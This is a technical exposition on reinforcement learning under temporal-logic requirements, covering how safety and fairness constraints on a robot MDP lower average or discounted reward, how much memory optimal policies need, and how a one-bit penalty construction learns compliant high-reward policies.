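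### Price and shortfall in the running example

Staying in H gives a reward of 3 per step, so the best average reward with no requirement is 3. The safety half of the requirement, "never visit H", leaves only W and I, where the best average is 1, from staying in W. The safety half therefore lowers the best average reward by 2.

The fairness half, "visit I infinitely often", does not add to this loss. Suppose the agent repeatedly stays in W for k steps, moves to I and comes straight back. Each round has k steps with reward 1 and two with reward 0, so the average is k/(k+2). This is 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 198. No k gives exactly 1, but the average approaches 1 as k grows, so the least upper bound is 1 and the loss from the whole requirement is still 2.

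The agent can do without the counter if it acts randomly. Suppose it leaves W with probability p at each step and always returns from I at once. It then stays in W for (1−p)/p steps on average before each trip, and its average reward is

$$\frac{(1-p)/p}{(1-p)/p+2}=\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

With p = 1/199, the average stay is 198 steps and the shortfall is again 0.01. The gaps between visits now vary, and about one stay in 150 lasts more than 1,000 steps. A deterministic memoryless policy does much worse because it can only alternate between W and I or stay in I, and it earns 0 either way.

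As p shrinks, the average approaches 1, but at p = 0 the agent never leaves W and violates the requirement. Going from p = 0.000001 to p = 0 raises the average by 0.000002. A slight error in the reward estimate could therefore make either the violating policy or a nearly optimal one appear better.

To earn exactly 1, the agent has to make its stays in W longer and longer. With the doubling stays described earlier, n rounds contain 2^n − 1 paid steps and 2n unpaid ones. After 20 rounds the average is 0.99996, and it tends to 1. Stays of 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough too, since the average after n rounds is then

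$$\frac{n(n+1)/2}{n(n+1)/2+2n}=\frac{n+1}{n+5}.$$

The slower schedule is better for the robot's owner. After a year at one step per second, a robot following it inspects about every 2.2 hours and has an average reward of 0.9995. Under the doubling schedule, the thirtieth stay alone lasts 17 years.

### Why rare visits cost nothing inside a component

The same thing happens in every accepting end component of the product MDP. Among policies that stay in the component, those that take accepting edges infinitely often with probability one can get arbitrarily close to the best average reward achievable there without the requirement. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this for parity conditions, which include Büchi acceptance as a special case.

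One direction is immediate, because adding a requirement can't raise the best average. For the other direction, call the best unrestricted average v\*. It is the same from every state, as in any communicating MDP. The proof combines two memoryless policies. A "reward policy" earns v\* but may never take an accepting edge, and a "visiting policy" heads for an accepting edge and reaches one with probability one. The agent alternates between them in rounds. In round i it does the following:

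1. It follows the visiting policy until it takes an accepting edge. Call the number of steps this takes k_i.
2. It then follows the reward policy for ℓ_i steps. This number must be large enough for the expected average over those steps to be within 1/i of v\*, and at least i·k_i·β, where β is the largest reward.

If the rewards are non-negative, the expected average over round i is at least

$$\frac{\ell_i\,(v^*-1/i)}{k_i+\ell_i}\;\ge\; v^*-\frac1i-\frac{k_i\,\beta}{\ell_i}\;\ge\; v^*-\frac2i.$$

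The loss per round tends to zero, so the long-run average is v\*. The agent also meets the requirement, because it takes an accepting edge in each of infinitely many rounds. In the running example, the visiting policy needs two steps, one to reach I and one to leave it by the accepting edge, so the recipe includes at least 2i steps of work in round i. In round 10, that minimum gives 20 rewarded steps out of 22.

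This argument is about expected reward, which could in principle be an average of very good and very bad runs. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out inside an end component. The reward policy may settle into any of several loops, but each must earn v\*. If one earned less, another would have to earn more, and the agent could go there and earn more than v\*, which is impossible. They conclude that a single policy can meet the requirement and average at least v\* on the same run, with probability one. Their written proof lets round i miss its target with probability up to 1/i. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so it is safer to lengthen the rounds until the probability is at most 1/i².

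Linear programming gives another view of the theorem. The standard program for the best average has a variable for the fraction of steps the agent spends on each action. In the running example, its solution sets "stay in W" to 1 and the moves to and from I to 0. The doubling schedule matches these values even though the agent moves infinitely often, because the moves make up a vanishing fraction of its steps. Average reward depends only on how frequent the visits are, so infinitely many visits can leave it unchanged if they become rare enough.

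### How much memory the last bit of reward takes

The policy in the proof needs a counter that grows without limit. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a policy with a bounded counter can get within any ε of v\*. The agent uses the same two policies but makes every round the same length. In each round, it follows the visiting policy for n steps, where n is the number of states, and then the reward policy for a fixed number of steps, at least nβ/ε. The average reward is then within 2ε of v\*.

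The visiting policy may now run out of time before it takes an accepting edge. But if η is the smallest non-zero transition probability and n is the number of states, each round succeeds with probability at least η^n, so infinitely many rounds succeed with probability one. The wait between successes can still be very long. With ten states and η = 1/10, the bound guarantees an average of only one success per ten billion rounds.

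Randomness can replace the counter here as well. The agent follows the reward policy but, with a small probability p at each step, picks a random action from the component instead. It therefore keeps visiting the whole component, including the accepting edges. As p shrinks, the agent spends almost all its time in the reward policy's loops, which all have average reward v\*, so its own average reward tends to v\*.

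A finite-memory policy can attain v\* only in special cases. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if some deterministic finite-memory policy attains it, then a deterministic memoryless one does too. Suppose a finite-memory policy attains v\* and takes accepting edges forever. Its long-run behaviour can be split into loops that a memoryless policy could follow. None of these loops can earn more than v\*, so none can earn less without lowering the average. A loop that contains an accepting edge therefore also earns v\*, and the agent could follow that loop alone. In the running example, only "stay in W" earns 1, and it has no accepting edge, so no finite amount of memory is enough. If staying in I also earned 1, the agent could stay there without losing any average reward.

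A designer can use a linear program to find out which case applies. The program fixes the average reward at v\* and maximises the fraction of steps spent on accepting edges. If the maximum is positive, a memoryless policy attains v\*. If it is zero, attaining v\* requires infinite memory.

According to Chatterjee and Doyen, if some policy can achieve an average reward of more than ν, a finite-memory policy can too, but the agent may need infinite memory to achieve an average of at least ν.

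In the running example, the best average reward for a deterministic policy with m memory values can be calculated exactly. The environment is also deterministic, so the agent eventually repeats a cycle. In each cycle it is in W at most m times, once for each memory value, and it leaves at least once. It therefore has at most m − 1 rewarded steps and at least two unrewarded ones, so its average is at most (m−1)/(m+1). Coming within 0.01 of an average of 1 takes 199 memory values. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, shows for a nearly identical two-state example that a deterministic policy needs at least b/2 memory values to reach an average of 1 − 1/b. Najib also proves a matching upper bound. For a fixed environment and requirement, the number of memory values needs to grow at most in proportion to the denominator of the target average.

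These memory requirements are small in practice. A counter with 199 values fits in eight bits. Even the infinite-memory policy with stays of 1, 2, 3 and so on stores only the current round number and the time since the round began. Neither number would overflow a 64-bit counter within the age of the universe, even at a billion steps per second. To get the last bit of reward, the owner gives up regular inspection, since the gaps between inspections grow without limit.

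The result about finite memory depends on requiring the specification to hold only with probability one, rather than on every run. In the earlier two-lamp example, one demand had to hold on every run, and the agent needed infinite memory. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, point out that in some such cases every finite-memory policy that meets the first demand has probability zero of meeting the second, although an infinite-memory policy meets it with probability one.

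Yamauchi and Tei also study how hard it is to decide whether a finite-memory policy can meet one requirement on every run while attaining the best probability of meeting another. Their agent faces an opponent as well as chance, and each requirement is a list of conditions of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so must that". This problem is complete for P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NP. For an MDP with a single probability-one requirement, the question can be decided in polynomial time with the linear program above.

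### Where a real price comes from

The theorem compares policies within one accepting end component, so a price can only arise from what the requirement keeps the agent from reaching or from staying in. Chatterjee and colleagues compute the bound for a whole MDP in three steps, after restricting the product to the region where probability one is attainable:

1. Find the maximal accepting end components.
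2. Compute the best average in each one, ignoring the requirement.
3. Treat each component as an exit that pays this average forever, and find the highest expected payment the agent can secure.

All three steps take polynomial time. For a designer who knows the transition probabilities, the tool *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) finds a policy with the highest average reward among those that meet a temporal-logic requirement. Running such a calculation with and without the requirement shows how much the requirement lowers the highest achievable average reward.

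In the running example, the entire loss in average reward comes from deleting the move to H. Weakening "never visit H" to "visit H only finitely often" would expose the owner to the hazard without reducing that loss. The agent could collect a reward of 3 per step in H for a million steps, but it would eventually have to leave, and a finite stay doesn't affect the long-run average.

A less artificial example from Chatterjee and colleagues is a controller that shares one resource between two clients. At each step, each client independently requests the resource with probability 1/2. The controller earns 1 per client per step, except that it earns nothing for a client whose request it delays. It would earn 2 per step if it could grant the resource to both clients at once, but the specification forbids this, so it loses 1 whenever both ask. It does best by serving the waiting client at the next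 step, since delaying that client again would certainly lose another 1. This earns 5/3 on average, so forbidding simultaneous grants lowers the average reward by 1/3. A simpler controller that alternates between the clients regardless of requests earns 3/2, which is 1/6 less than the better controller. The specification also requires every request to succeed eventually, but this does not lower the average reward further, because the better controller never keeps a client waiting for more than one step. A worst-case analysis would not distinguish the two controllers, because both earn only 1 per step if both clients make requests at every step.

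The requirement can also lower the average reward by forcing the agent to settle in a component with lower reward. Suppose a robot chooses once between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a workshop that gives a reward of 5 per step but has no inspection point, and the other leads to a yard that gives 2 and has one. Requiring the robot to "visit an inspection point infinitely often" then lowers its best average reward from 5 to 2. If the robot could walk back and forth between the workshop and the yard, they would form a single component and the requirement would not lower the best average reward. This would still be true if each attempt to leave the workshop had only a 1% chance of success and otherwise left the robot where it was. The trips would take longer, but the robot could make them rare enough not to affect its average reward.

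When chance decides where the agent ends up, the bound is an expected value. Suppose a lift takes the robot with equal probability to a component with average reward 5 or one with average reward 1, and both have inspection points. The lift's expected average reward is 3, which is higher than the yard's, although half the runs average only 1. An owner who wants at least 2 on almost every run should use Chatterjee and Doyen's criterion, which requires the specification and the reward threshold to hold together with probability one. The robot should choose the yard under that criterion.

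Safety and fairness can interact, as in the earlier variant of the running example, where the move from W to I slips into H with probability 1/10. An agent that starts in I and only has to avoid H can move to W and stay there, earning an average reward of 1. If it also has to visit I infinitely often, it can't leave I, because returning from W risks slipping into H. It then earns 0, so the fairness requirement now lowers the average reward by 1, however small the chance of slipping.

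Some fairness specifications have a price even when nothing is unsafe. For "from some point on, always be in I", the only accepting end component consists of staying in I, which pays nothing. These are the results for the original running example, starting in W:

| Requirement | Least upper bound | Price | Memory needed to attain the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | none |
| I infinitely often | 3 | 0 | infinite |
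| Never H | 1 | 2 | none |
| Never H, and I infinitely often | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| H only finitely often, and I infinitely often | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| From some point on, always in I | 0 | 3 | none |

In the second row, the agent spends most of its time in H and travels through W to I and back less and less often. Each trip includes four moves that give no reward.

A requirement that doesn't lower the best average reward under chance may lower it if we treat chance as an opponent. Suppose that the door from I back to W opens with probability 1/10 at each attempt. A trip then has 11 steps without reward on average, and the agent can still bring its average as close to 1 as it likes. An opponent who controlled the door could keep it shut once the agent entered I. The agent's average would then be 0, so the fairness half of the requirement would lower the best average by 1 instead of leaving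 it unchanged. Finite memory is still nearly as good as infinite memory against an opponent. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) shows that whenever the agent can meet the requirement against an opponent, then for any ε > 0 some finite-memory policy meets it and comes within ε of the best average the agent can guarantee.

### Deadlines

Requiring visits to I "infinitely often" need not reduce average reward much, because it sets no limit on the waiting time. If the robot's owner wants every N consecutive steps to include a visit to I, the agent needs at least one trip in every N steps, and each trip has two steps without reward. The best average is then 1 − 2/N, so for N = 200 the agent loses 0.01 per step. The earlier policy with k = 198 loses the same amount, but without a deadline its owner could reduce the loss by choosing a larger k. With the deadline,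 a larger k would violate the requirement, so the loss of 2/N is unavoidable.

In return, an optimal policy exists and is easy to find. A missed deadline can be detected after N steps without a visit, so "a visit in every N steps" is a safety specification. The automaton counts the steps since the last visit, and the designer deletes the action "stay in W" when only just enough time remains to reach I. This leaves an ordinary average-reward problem.

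Hard deadlines reduce average reward much more in a random environment. Suppose the move from W to I fails with probability 1/10 and leaves the agent in W. For any N, the move has a non-zero probability of failing enough times in a row to miss the deadline. An agent that starts in I can therefore meet the deadline with probability one only by never leaving, and it then earns nothing. The loss in average reward due to the deadline rises from 2/N to 1, even if N is a million. Without the deadline, the unreliable move adds nothing to the loss.

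A designer could instead set a minimum frequency of visits, using what *MULTIGAIN 2.0* calls "steady-state constraints". Requiring the agent to spend at least 1/200 of its steps in I lowers average reward by 0.005 per step, half as much as the deadline with N = 200. The loss is smaller because the agent can make several visits in one trip. It can stay in I for a day and then in W for 199 days, which makes the effect of the two moves on average reward negligible. The unreliable move doesn't increase the loss either. But the constraint doesn't limit the time between visits, so an owner who needs an inspection every day would have to use the deadline and accept the larger loss.

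The same problem can affect the reward. Gaba (2026) notes in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that a run can satisfy a long-run objective and still behave badly over arbitrarily long finite stretches. "Window" objectives prevent this by requiring the average reward to reach a given level within ℓ steps, counted from every step after some finite beginning. In the running example, an agent that has just set out for I faces two steps without reward and can then collect at most ℓ − 2 in the rest of the window. The highest level it can guarantee while still visiting I infinitely often is therefore 1 − 2/ℓ, however rare the trips are. Switching ever more rarely between two policies no longer removes the loss, because the agent has only a bounded number of steps to make up for each trip.

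### Discounting lets the agent postpone its duty

A requirement can reduce discounted reward by a completely different amount than it reduces average reward. Zeitler and colleagues give an example with three states: a start, a state with reward 1 and a goal with reward 0. From the start, the agent can go to the rewarding state, which always leads back to the start, or to the goal, which it can never leave. The requirement is to visit the goal infinitely often, which here means reaching it once.

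With no requirement, the agent alternates between the start and the paying state forever. Its discounted reward is

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is about 4.74 for γ = 0.9. If it visits the paying state k times before going to the goal, it earns

$$\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{2k})}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The average reward is 4.16 for k = 10 and approaches 4.74 as k grows. The least upper bound for policies that meet the requirement is therefore still 4.74, so the requirement does not lower it. But no policy that meets the requirement earns 4.74, because the agent has to go to the goal eventually, and for any policy that does, another one goes later and earns a little more.

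Under average reward, the alternating agent earns 1/2, and an agent that reaches the goal earns 0 no matter how long it waited. The requirement therefore lowers the average reward by 1/2. Every policy that meets the requirement attains the bound of 0, so delaying does not improve the average.

The two criteria can also disagree about which policies are good. In the original running example with γ = 0.99, an agent that works in W for 1,000 steps, then goes to I and stays there, has a discounted reward within 0.005 of the upper bound of 100. Its average reward is 0, so its shortfall under the average criterion is 1. Near-optimal discounted reward therefore does not show that an agent will keep working in the long run.

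Zeitler and colleagues prove that, despite the missing optimum, the discounted problem is easy to approximate. For every ε above zero, a polynomial-time algorithm either reports that no policy meets the given omega-regular requirement with probability one, or returns one that does and whose discounted reward is within ε of the least upper bound. The algorithm works on the product MDP:

1. It restricts the product to the region where probability one is attainable.
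2. It computes a memoryless policy with the highest discounted reward in this region, ignoring the requirement.
3. It computes a memoryless policy that meets the requirement with probability one from every state of the region.
4. It combines them into a policy that follows the high-reward policy for k steps and the satisfying policy from then on.

If the rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the switch loses at most everything that the agent could still have earned after k steps:

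$$\frac{\gamma^{k}\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The algorithm sets k large enough to make this smaller than ε. With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, 66 steps are enough. With γ = 0.99999, it takes about 1.6 million steps. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent may put off meeting the requirement.

Zeitler and colleagues also show that a memoryless policy can do equally well if it acts randomly. They compute how often the policy that switches after k steps takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. In each state, the memoryless policy then chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share. In the three-state example with k = 10, the agent goes to the goal with probability about 0.026 whenever it is at the start. It again earns 4.16 and reaches the goal with probability one.

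A single switch isn't enough under average reward, because the first k steps don't affect the long-run average. The agent has to keep returning to the rewarding behaviour after each accepting edge, and Kazemi and colleagues show how it can learn to do this without knowing the transition probabilities.

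## Learning a high-reward policy that keeps returning to an accepting edge

Adding a bonus w to the ordinary reward for every accepting edge fails to teach both aims, even in the running example. After the designer deletes H, the agent can stay in W for 1 per step, stay in I for w per step, or work for k steps between visits to I, which averages (k + w)/(k + 2) per step. If w is below 1, the agent earns the most reward by staying in W and never inspects anything; if w is above 1, it earns the most by staying in I and never works. At w = 1 the two tie, and going back and forth still earns less. No bonus makes the desired policy optimal, because a bonus rewards frequent visits, while the requirement is only that the visits never stop.

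Kazemi and colleagues (2026) rank the two aims instead of adding them. The agent maximises the probability of meeting the requirement, and among policies that are equally likely to meet it, prefers the one that earns more of the owner's reward (the "external" reward). This ranking is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

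### One extra bit

The construction adds one bit to the product of environment and automaton. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the external reward, but at each step the bit turns to 1 with probability β. The agent then receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting edge, which turns the bit back to 0.

Let r be the external reward of a step, d the penalty per step while the bit is 1, and c the penalty for a reset. Both penalties are negative.

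| Bit | Agent's move | Reward to the learner | Bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any step in the environment | r | 1 with probability β, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | a step without an accepting edge | r + d | 1 |
| 1 | a step with an accepting edge | r + d | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | reset the automaton | c | unchanged |
| 1 | reset the bit | c | 0 |

Neither reset changes the environment's state. The penalty d must be below r_min − r_max, the lowest external reward minus the highest, so that the best step with the bit at 1 yields less reward than the worst step with the bit at 0. Accepting edges give no extra reward while the bit is 0, so the agent has no incentive to seek them out then.

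The automaton reset serves the same purpose as in the simpler reset machine. The bit reset matters when the environment has no accepting edge, because without it the bit could never return to 0 and the product would not be communicating. The learner can't know in advance whether the environment has an accepting edge.

In the running example without H, the agent works in W until the bit turns to 1, which takes 1/β steps on average. It then moves to I and comes straight back, and the step out of I is the accepting edge. Each round therefore has 1/β paid steps and two unpaid ones, so the external average is

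$$\frac{1/\beta}{1/\beta+2}=\frac{1}{1+2\beta}.$$

| β | External average | Trips to I per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.714 | 143,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.909 | 45,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.990 | 5,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 500 |

With β = 0.005, a randomized policy with one bit of memory earns as much as the deterministic policy that counts 198 steps of work before each trip.

### What the theorem guarantees

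Let v\* be the least upper bound on the external average of policies that meet the requirement with probability one. If no policy can meet it, v\* is simply the best external average. As before, the environment must be communicating and the requirement an absolute liveness specification, so "never H" still has to be enforced by deletion. Kazemi and colleagues prove the following:

For any ε > 0, if β > 0 is small enough (depending on ε) and c is negative enough (depending on ε and β), then every deterministic memoryless policy on the extended product that maximises the learner's average reward also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement and has an external average of at least v\* − ε.

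In a communicating environment, the best probability of meeting the requirement is 0 or 1. If it is 0, a large enough reset penalty rules out endless resetting. The bit could then return to 0 infinitely often only through infinitely many accepting edges, which would meet the requirement and so has probability 0 here. The bit therefore eventually stays at 1. Every later step carries the same penalty d, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the agent maximises the external reward.

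Now suppose the best probability is 1. The proof compares the optimal policy with a reference policy. While the bit is 0, the reference policy earns v\* inside an accepting end component. When the bit turns to 1, it makes a detour to an accepting edge and then goes back to the state it left. Let T be an upper bound on the expected length of a detour. No step of a detour pays less than r_min + d, and a detour begins once per 1/β steps of uninterrupted work on average. The learner's average reward under the reference policy is therefore at least

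$$\frac{v^*+\beta T\,(r_{\min}+d)}{1+\beta T}\;\ge\; v^*-\beta T\,(v^*-r_{\min}-d).$$

This approaches v\* as β shrinks. Two kinds of policy could violate the requirement, and both do worse:

- An agent that leaves the bit at 1 forever averages at most r_max + d, which is below r_min and therefore below v\*. For small β, the reference policy beats it.
- An agent that keeps resetting does worse than the reference policy once c is negative enough, by the same argument as for the simpler reset machine. How negative c must be depends on β, so β has to be fixed first.

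An optimal policy therefore returns the bit to 0 infinitely often with only finitely many resets, which requires taking accepting edges infinitely often. The steps before the last reset can't make the run violate an absolute liveness specification, so the whole run satisfies it.

The external average follows from the fact that the learner never receives more than the external reward. The optimal policy's external average is at least its average for the learner, which is at least that of the reference policy. This gives v\* − ε whenever

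$$\beta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{T\,(v^*-r_{\min}-d)}.$$

In the running example with d = −2, T is 2 and the right-hand side is ε/6. For ε = 0.01, the bound requires a β of about 0.0017, although by the exact formula 0.005 is small enough.

### Why the reset penalty comes last

A reset penalty that is safe for one β can be too small for a lower one. Keep W and I, but change the requirement to "from some point on, always be in I". An agent that obeys stays in I, earns no external reward and pays d once in a while, so its average for the learner is dβ/(1 + β). An agent that disobeys can work in W and reset the bit each time it turns to 1, for an average of (1 + βc)/(1 + β). Obeying pays better only if

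$$c<d-\frac1\beta.$$

With d = −2, c must be below −22 for β = 0.05 and below −202 for β = 0.005. If a designer trains an agent successfully with c = −100 and β = 0.05, then lowers β to 0.005 to gain a little reward, the new agent never settles in I.

The proof by Kazemi and colleagues includes an explicit value for c\*, which in this notation is

$$\frac{d}{\beta}-\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,r_{\max}.$$

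This value isn't always safe, because the formula assumes that a policy that resets forever does so about once every 1/β steps. Suppose the requirement is FG a. The agent can rest in a cell labelled a for no reward, or walk round a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step and has 1,000 cells labelled a and one without the label. On the loop, it can guess "always a", use accepting edges to clear the bit whenever it turns to 1, and reset the automaton once per round. With β = 0.05 and d = −2, the formula gives −59. Even at c = −60, the learner's average reward is about 0.85 on the loop and about −0.1 at rest, so the agent chooses the loop and violates the requirement on every round. Resting has the higher average only when c is below about −1,000. The theorem still holds, because some safe c exists for every β, but the designer can't calculate it from β and the range of rewards alone.

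### Letting β shrink

With a fixed β, the policy has finite memory, and its external average in the running example is always below 1. Kazemi and colleagues remove this shortfall without further training by keeping the learned policy and replacing β at step i with β(i), which tends to zero. The detours become rarer over time, and the external average tends to v\*. The policy now needs infinite memory because it must track i.

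Their theorem requires only that β(i) tend to zero, which isn't enough. Take β(i) = 1/(i + 1)². An agent that starts in W then has a probability of

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(i+1)^2}\right)=\frac12$$

of never leaving. Even if it does leave, it makes only finitely many trips with probability one, because the chances of a new trip have a finite sum. It earns an average of 1 and violates the requirement. The theorem needs the extra condition that the β(i) add up to infinity. Then, however long the agent has been working, the bit turns to 1 again with probability one.

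Schedules that satisfy this condition can lead to very different numbers of trips. With β(i) = 1/(i + 1) and one step per second, the robot makes only about 17 trips in its first year. The chance that no trip starts between steps m and 2m is about one half, so the waits grow in proportion to how long the robot has been running. With β(i) = 1/√(i + 1), it makes about 11,000 trips in that year and still averages a reward of 0.9993 per step.

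### Seven case studies

Kazemi and colleagues tested the construction with Differential Q-learning on seven small environments. By default, the agent trained in a single run of one million steps without restarts, with β = 0.05 and step sizes α and η of 0.01, and took a random action one time in ten. They tuned the parameters by hand.

| Environment | States | Product states | Seconds | Probability of meeting the requirement | Average reward | Optimum | Size of reset penalty |
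|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infmem | 2 | 8 | 0.758 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 100 |
| vessels | 24 | 576 | 1.115 | 1 | −0.100 | 0 | 50 |
| grid4x4c4 | 16 | 512 | 1.959 | 1 | 0.004 | 0 | 50 |
| grid4x4c2 | 16 | 256 | 1.930 | 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 50 |
| grid5x5c4 | 25 | 800 | 1.977 | 1 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| grid5x5c2 | 25 | 400 | 1.872 | 1 | −0.001 | 0 | 60 |
| grid4x7 | 28 | 896 | 1.741 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 | 100 |

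The agent met the requirement with probability one in every environment, and its average reward was close to optimal in all but "vessels", where it was 0.1 below the optimum. The tests show that the construction can work on small problems, but they don't compare it with other methods.

The reward column is less reliable than the probability column. The environment "infmem" has the same structure as the running example without H, since staying in one state earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and the agent must visit the other state infinitely often. With β = 0.05, the long-run average reward should be 0.909. An average of 0.999 would require a β of about 0.0005.

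The paper describes the figure only as an average over five runs. It can't be the learner's own estimate of the average reward at β = 0.05, because the penalties push that estimate below 0.909. Perhaps the team ran the learned policy with a smaller or shrinking β, which would fit the name "infmem", but they don't report doing so. The manual for an older version of their software, *Mungojerrie*, explains that a model checker computes the satisfaction probability of the learned policy, but it lists no setting for β and no method for measuring average reward. Two of the grids also have averages above the stated optimum of 0, which is impossible for a true long-run average. The reward figures therefore look like measurements from finite runs, with some error, rather than exact values for the stated β.

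### Choosing β and the penalties

A large β costs reward through frequent detours, but the loss isn't always as gradual as 1/(1 + 2β) suggests. Suppose I is further away, so that a round trip takes n unpaid steps, the last of which is the accepting step from I straight back to W. An agent that commutes then has an external average of 1/(1 + nβ). But it pays the penalty d on all n steps of each trip, while an agent that lives in I pays it only once each time the bit turns to 1. Commuting is better for the learner only if

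$$(n-1)\,|d|\,\beta<1+\beta.$$

With β = 0.05 and d = −2, this holds up to n = 11. At n = 12 the optimal policy is to stay in I forever, which meets the requirement but lowers the external average from about 0.65 to 0. Lowering β to 0.005 makes commuting worthwhile for trips of up to 101 steps.

The same inequality is a reason not to make d much lower than necessary. With β = 0.05, commuting is optimal for trips of up to 20 steps if d = −1.1, but only up to 3 steps if d = −10. Since d only has to be below r_min − r_max, which is −1 here, a value just under that limit is best.

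A small β slows learning. The agent needs separate estimates for the states with the bit at 1, and it mostly learns them during detours. At β = 0.0005, a million steps in the running example include only about 500 detours, not counting those caused by random exploration. In a large environment, the agent might need many more just to find a good route to an accepting edge. It might help to update the estimates for both values of the bit after every real step, as Shao and Kwiatkowska do for automaton states.

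A designer can also train with one β and run the policy with a smaller one, as in the theorem about shrinking β. Training with β = 0.05 gives the agent plenty of practice, and running the result with β = 0.0005 raises its average reward from 0.909 to 0.999. This works only if training has produced the right behaviour for both values of the bit, because an agent that has learned to stay in I will stay there whatever β is used later.

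A very large reset penalty avoids the problem of an unsafe c but disturbs learning. With α = η = 0.01 and all estimates at zero, the first exploratory reset lowers the estimated average reward by 0.01 if c = −100. If c = −10,000, the reset lowers the estimate by 1, which is the whole range of external rewards in the running example. The agent tries resets in many states before it learns to avoid them, so the estimate can take a long time to recover.

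### Other ways to rank a requirement and a reward

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, also separate the task from the quantity to optimise, in their case a cost to minimise. They treat the temporal-logic formula as a constraint, instead of following the usual practice of adjusting the costs until the agent happens to do the task. Their algorithm builds a model of the environment from samples and reduces the problem to reaching a target set.

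They assume a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses. In the running example, it could sample the move from W to I a thousand times without returning the robot to W each time. With this assumption, they bound the number of samples needed to guarantee both the task and a near-optimal cost. Kazemi and colleagues need no simulator, but their theorem is about the policy that is optimal for the learner's reward, and Differential Q-learning reaches such a policy only in the limit.

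*Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer weight several omega-regular requirements or put them in order of priority. In one example, two coins land heads with probabilities 1/12 and 1/4, and the agent may toss them up to four times or set both to heads. The first requirement is that the first coin never shows heads, and the second is that the second coin eventually does. With equal weights, four tosses are best, and they satisfy the two requirements with probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.68. If the first requirement has priority, the agent doesn't toss at all, and the second is satisfied with probability 0.

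The order of priorities can matter just as much. In a 4-by-7 grid, a robot moves two cells with probability p and one cell otherwise, if there is room. It should visit one of two pairs of cells infinitely often and avoid dangerous cells. If the visits have priority, it achieves them with probability one and stays out of danger with probability 1 − p(1 − p). If safety has priority, it always stays out of danger but achieves the visits only with probability p. For p = 1/2, the robot stays safe with probability 3/4 under the first order and achieves the visits with probability 1/2 under the second.

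Hahn and colleagues extend their earlier sink construction to combine the requirements into one numerical reward, which a standard learning algorithm can maximise. This reward can reproduce a strict order of priority only if it gives the higher-priority requirement enough weight. Even if that requirement has 100 times the weight of the next one, for example, the agent will still give up half a percentage point of its probability to make the next one certain. The method accepts safety specifications directly, but all its objectives are probabilities. It therefore cannot rank a robot that works between inspections above one that idles in I, since both meet the running requirement with probability one.

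| Method | What it optimises | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | the probability of one requirement, then average reward | a finite communicating MDP, an absolute liveness specification, suitable β, d and c | the learner's optimal policy meets the requirement if possible and comes within ε of v\* |
| Voloshin and colleagues, 2022 | cost, subject to a temporal-logic formula | a simulator that can sample any state and action | the task and a near-optimal cost after a bounded number of samples |
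| Hahn and colleagues, 2023 | probabilities of several requirements, weighted or in order | a finite MDP and automata that are good for MDPs | maximising the reward maximises the probabilities under the chosen preference |

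## Penalties for missed visits in deep reinforcement learning, and the reward lost

A table with one estimate for every state and action can't cover an aircraft whose position and speed vary continuously. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can also give estimates for states the agent has never visited. The standard algorithms maximise a single reward, usually discounted, so a requirement such as "visit the target infinitely often" has to be built into that reward. Zeitler and colleagues had proved that near-optimal discounted policies exist for such requirements, and they trained networks to find them using a deadline and a penalty. Their 2024 tests also show how much reward the trained agents lost.

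### An obligation with a deadline

The construction leaves the environment as it is. It adds a step counter and a record of whether the agent still has an obligation to visit the target:

1. Before a cut-off at step o, visits to the target change nothing.
2. From step o on, each visit ends the obligation with a small probability ξ.
3. If the obligation is still open at step m, the agent receives a large penalty p, once.

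The agent collects its ordinary reward throughout.

In the running example without H, suppose γ = 0.99, the requirement is "GF I", the cut-off is step 1,002, the deadline is step 1,202 and ξ = 0.05. An agent that stays in W forever earns a discounted reward of 100 but is certain to miss the deadline. An agent that stays in W for 1,000 steps and then stays in I earns 99.996. It has about 200 chances to end its obligation, so it misses the deadline with probability 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. If the penalty is worth 100 after discounting, the first agent's total is 0 and the second's is 99.99. Because the penalty comes so late, p has to be about 18 million to be worth 100 at the start.

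Without the cut-off, an agent could end its obligation with some early visits and then work in W for good. Because ξ is small, one or two visits after the cut-off are rarely enough.

In a random environment, a policy may stop visiting on some runs and not on others. Suppose every policy that can stop has a probability of at least q of being stuck away from the target by the cut-off. Suppose also that every policy that keeps visiting has a chance of at least u of ending the obligation in any stretch of n steps, where n is the number of states. After ℓ such stretches the obligation is still open with probability at most (1 − u)^ℓ. If the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and P is the discounted value of the penalty, two inequalities separate the policies:

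$$qP>\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2},\qquad P\,(1-u)^{\ell}<\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

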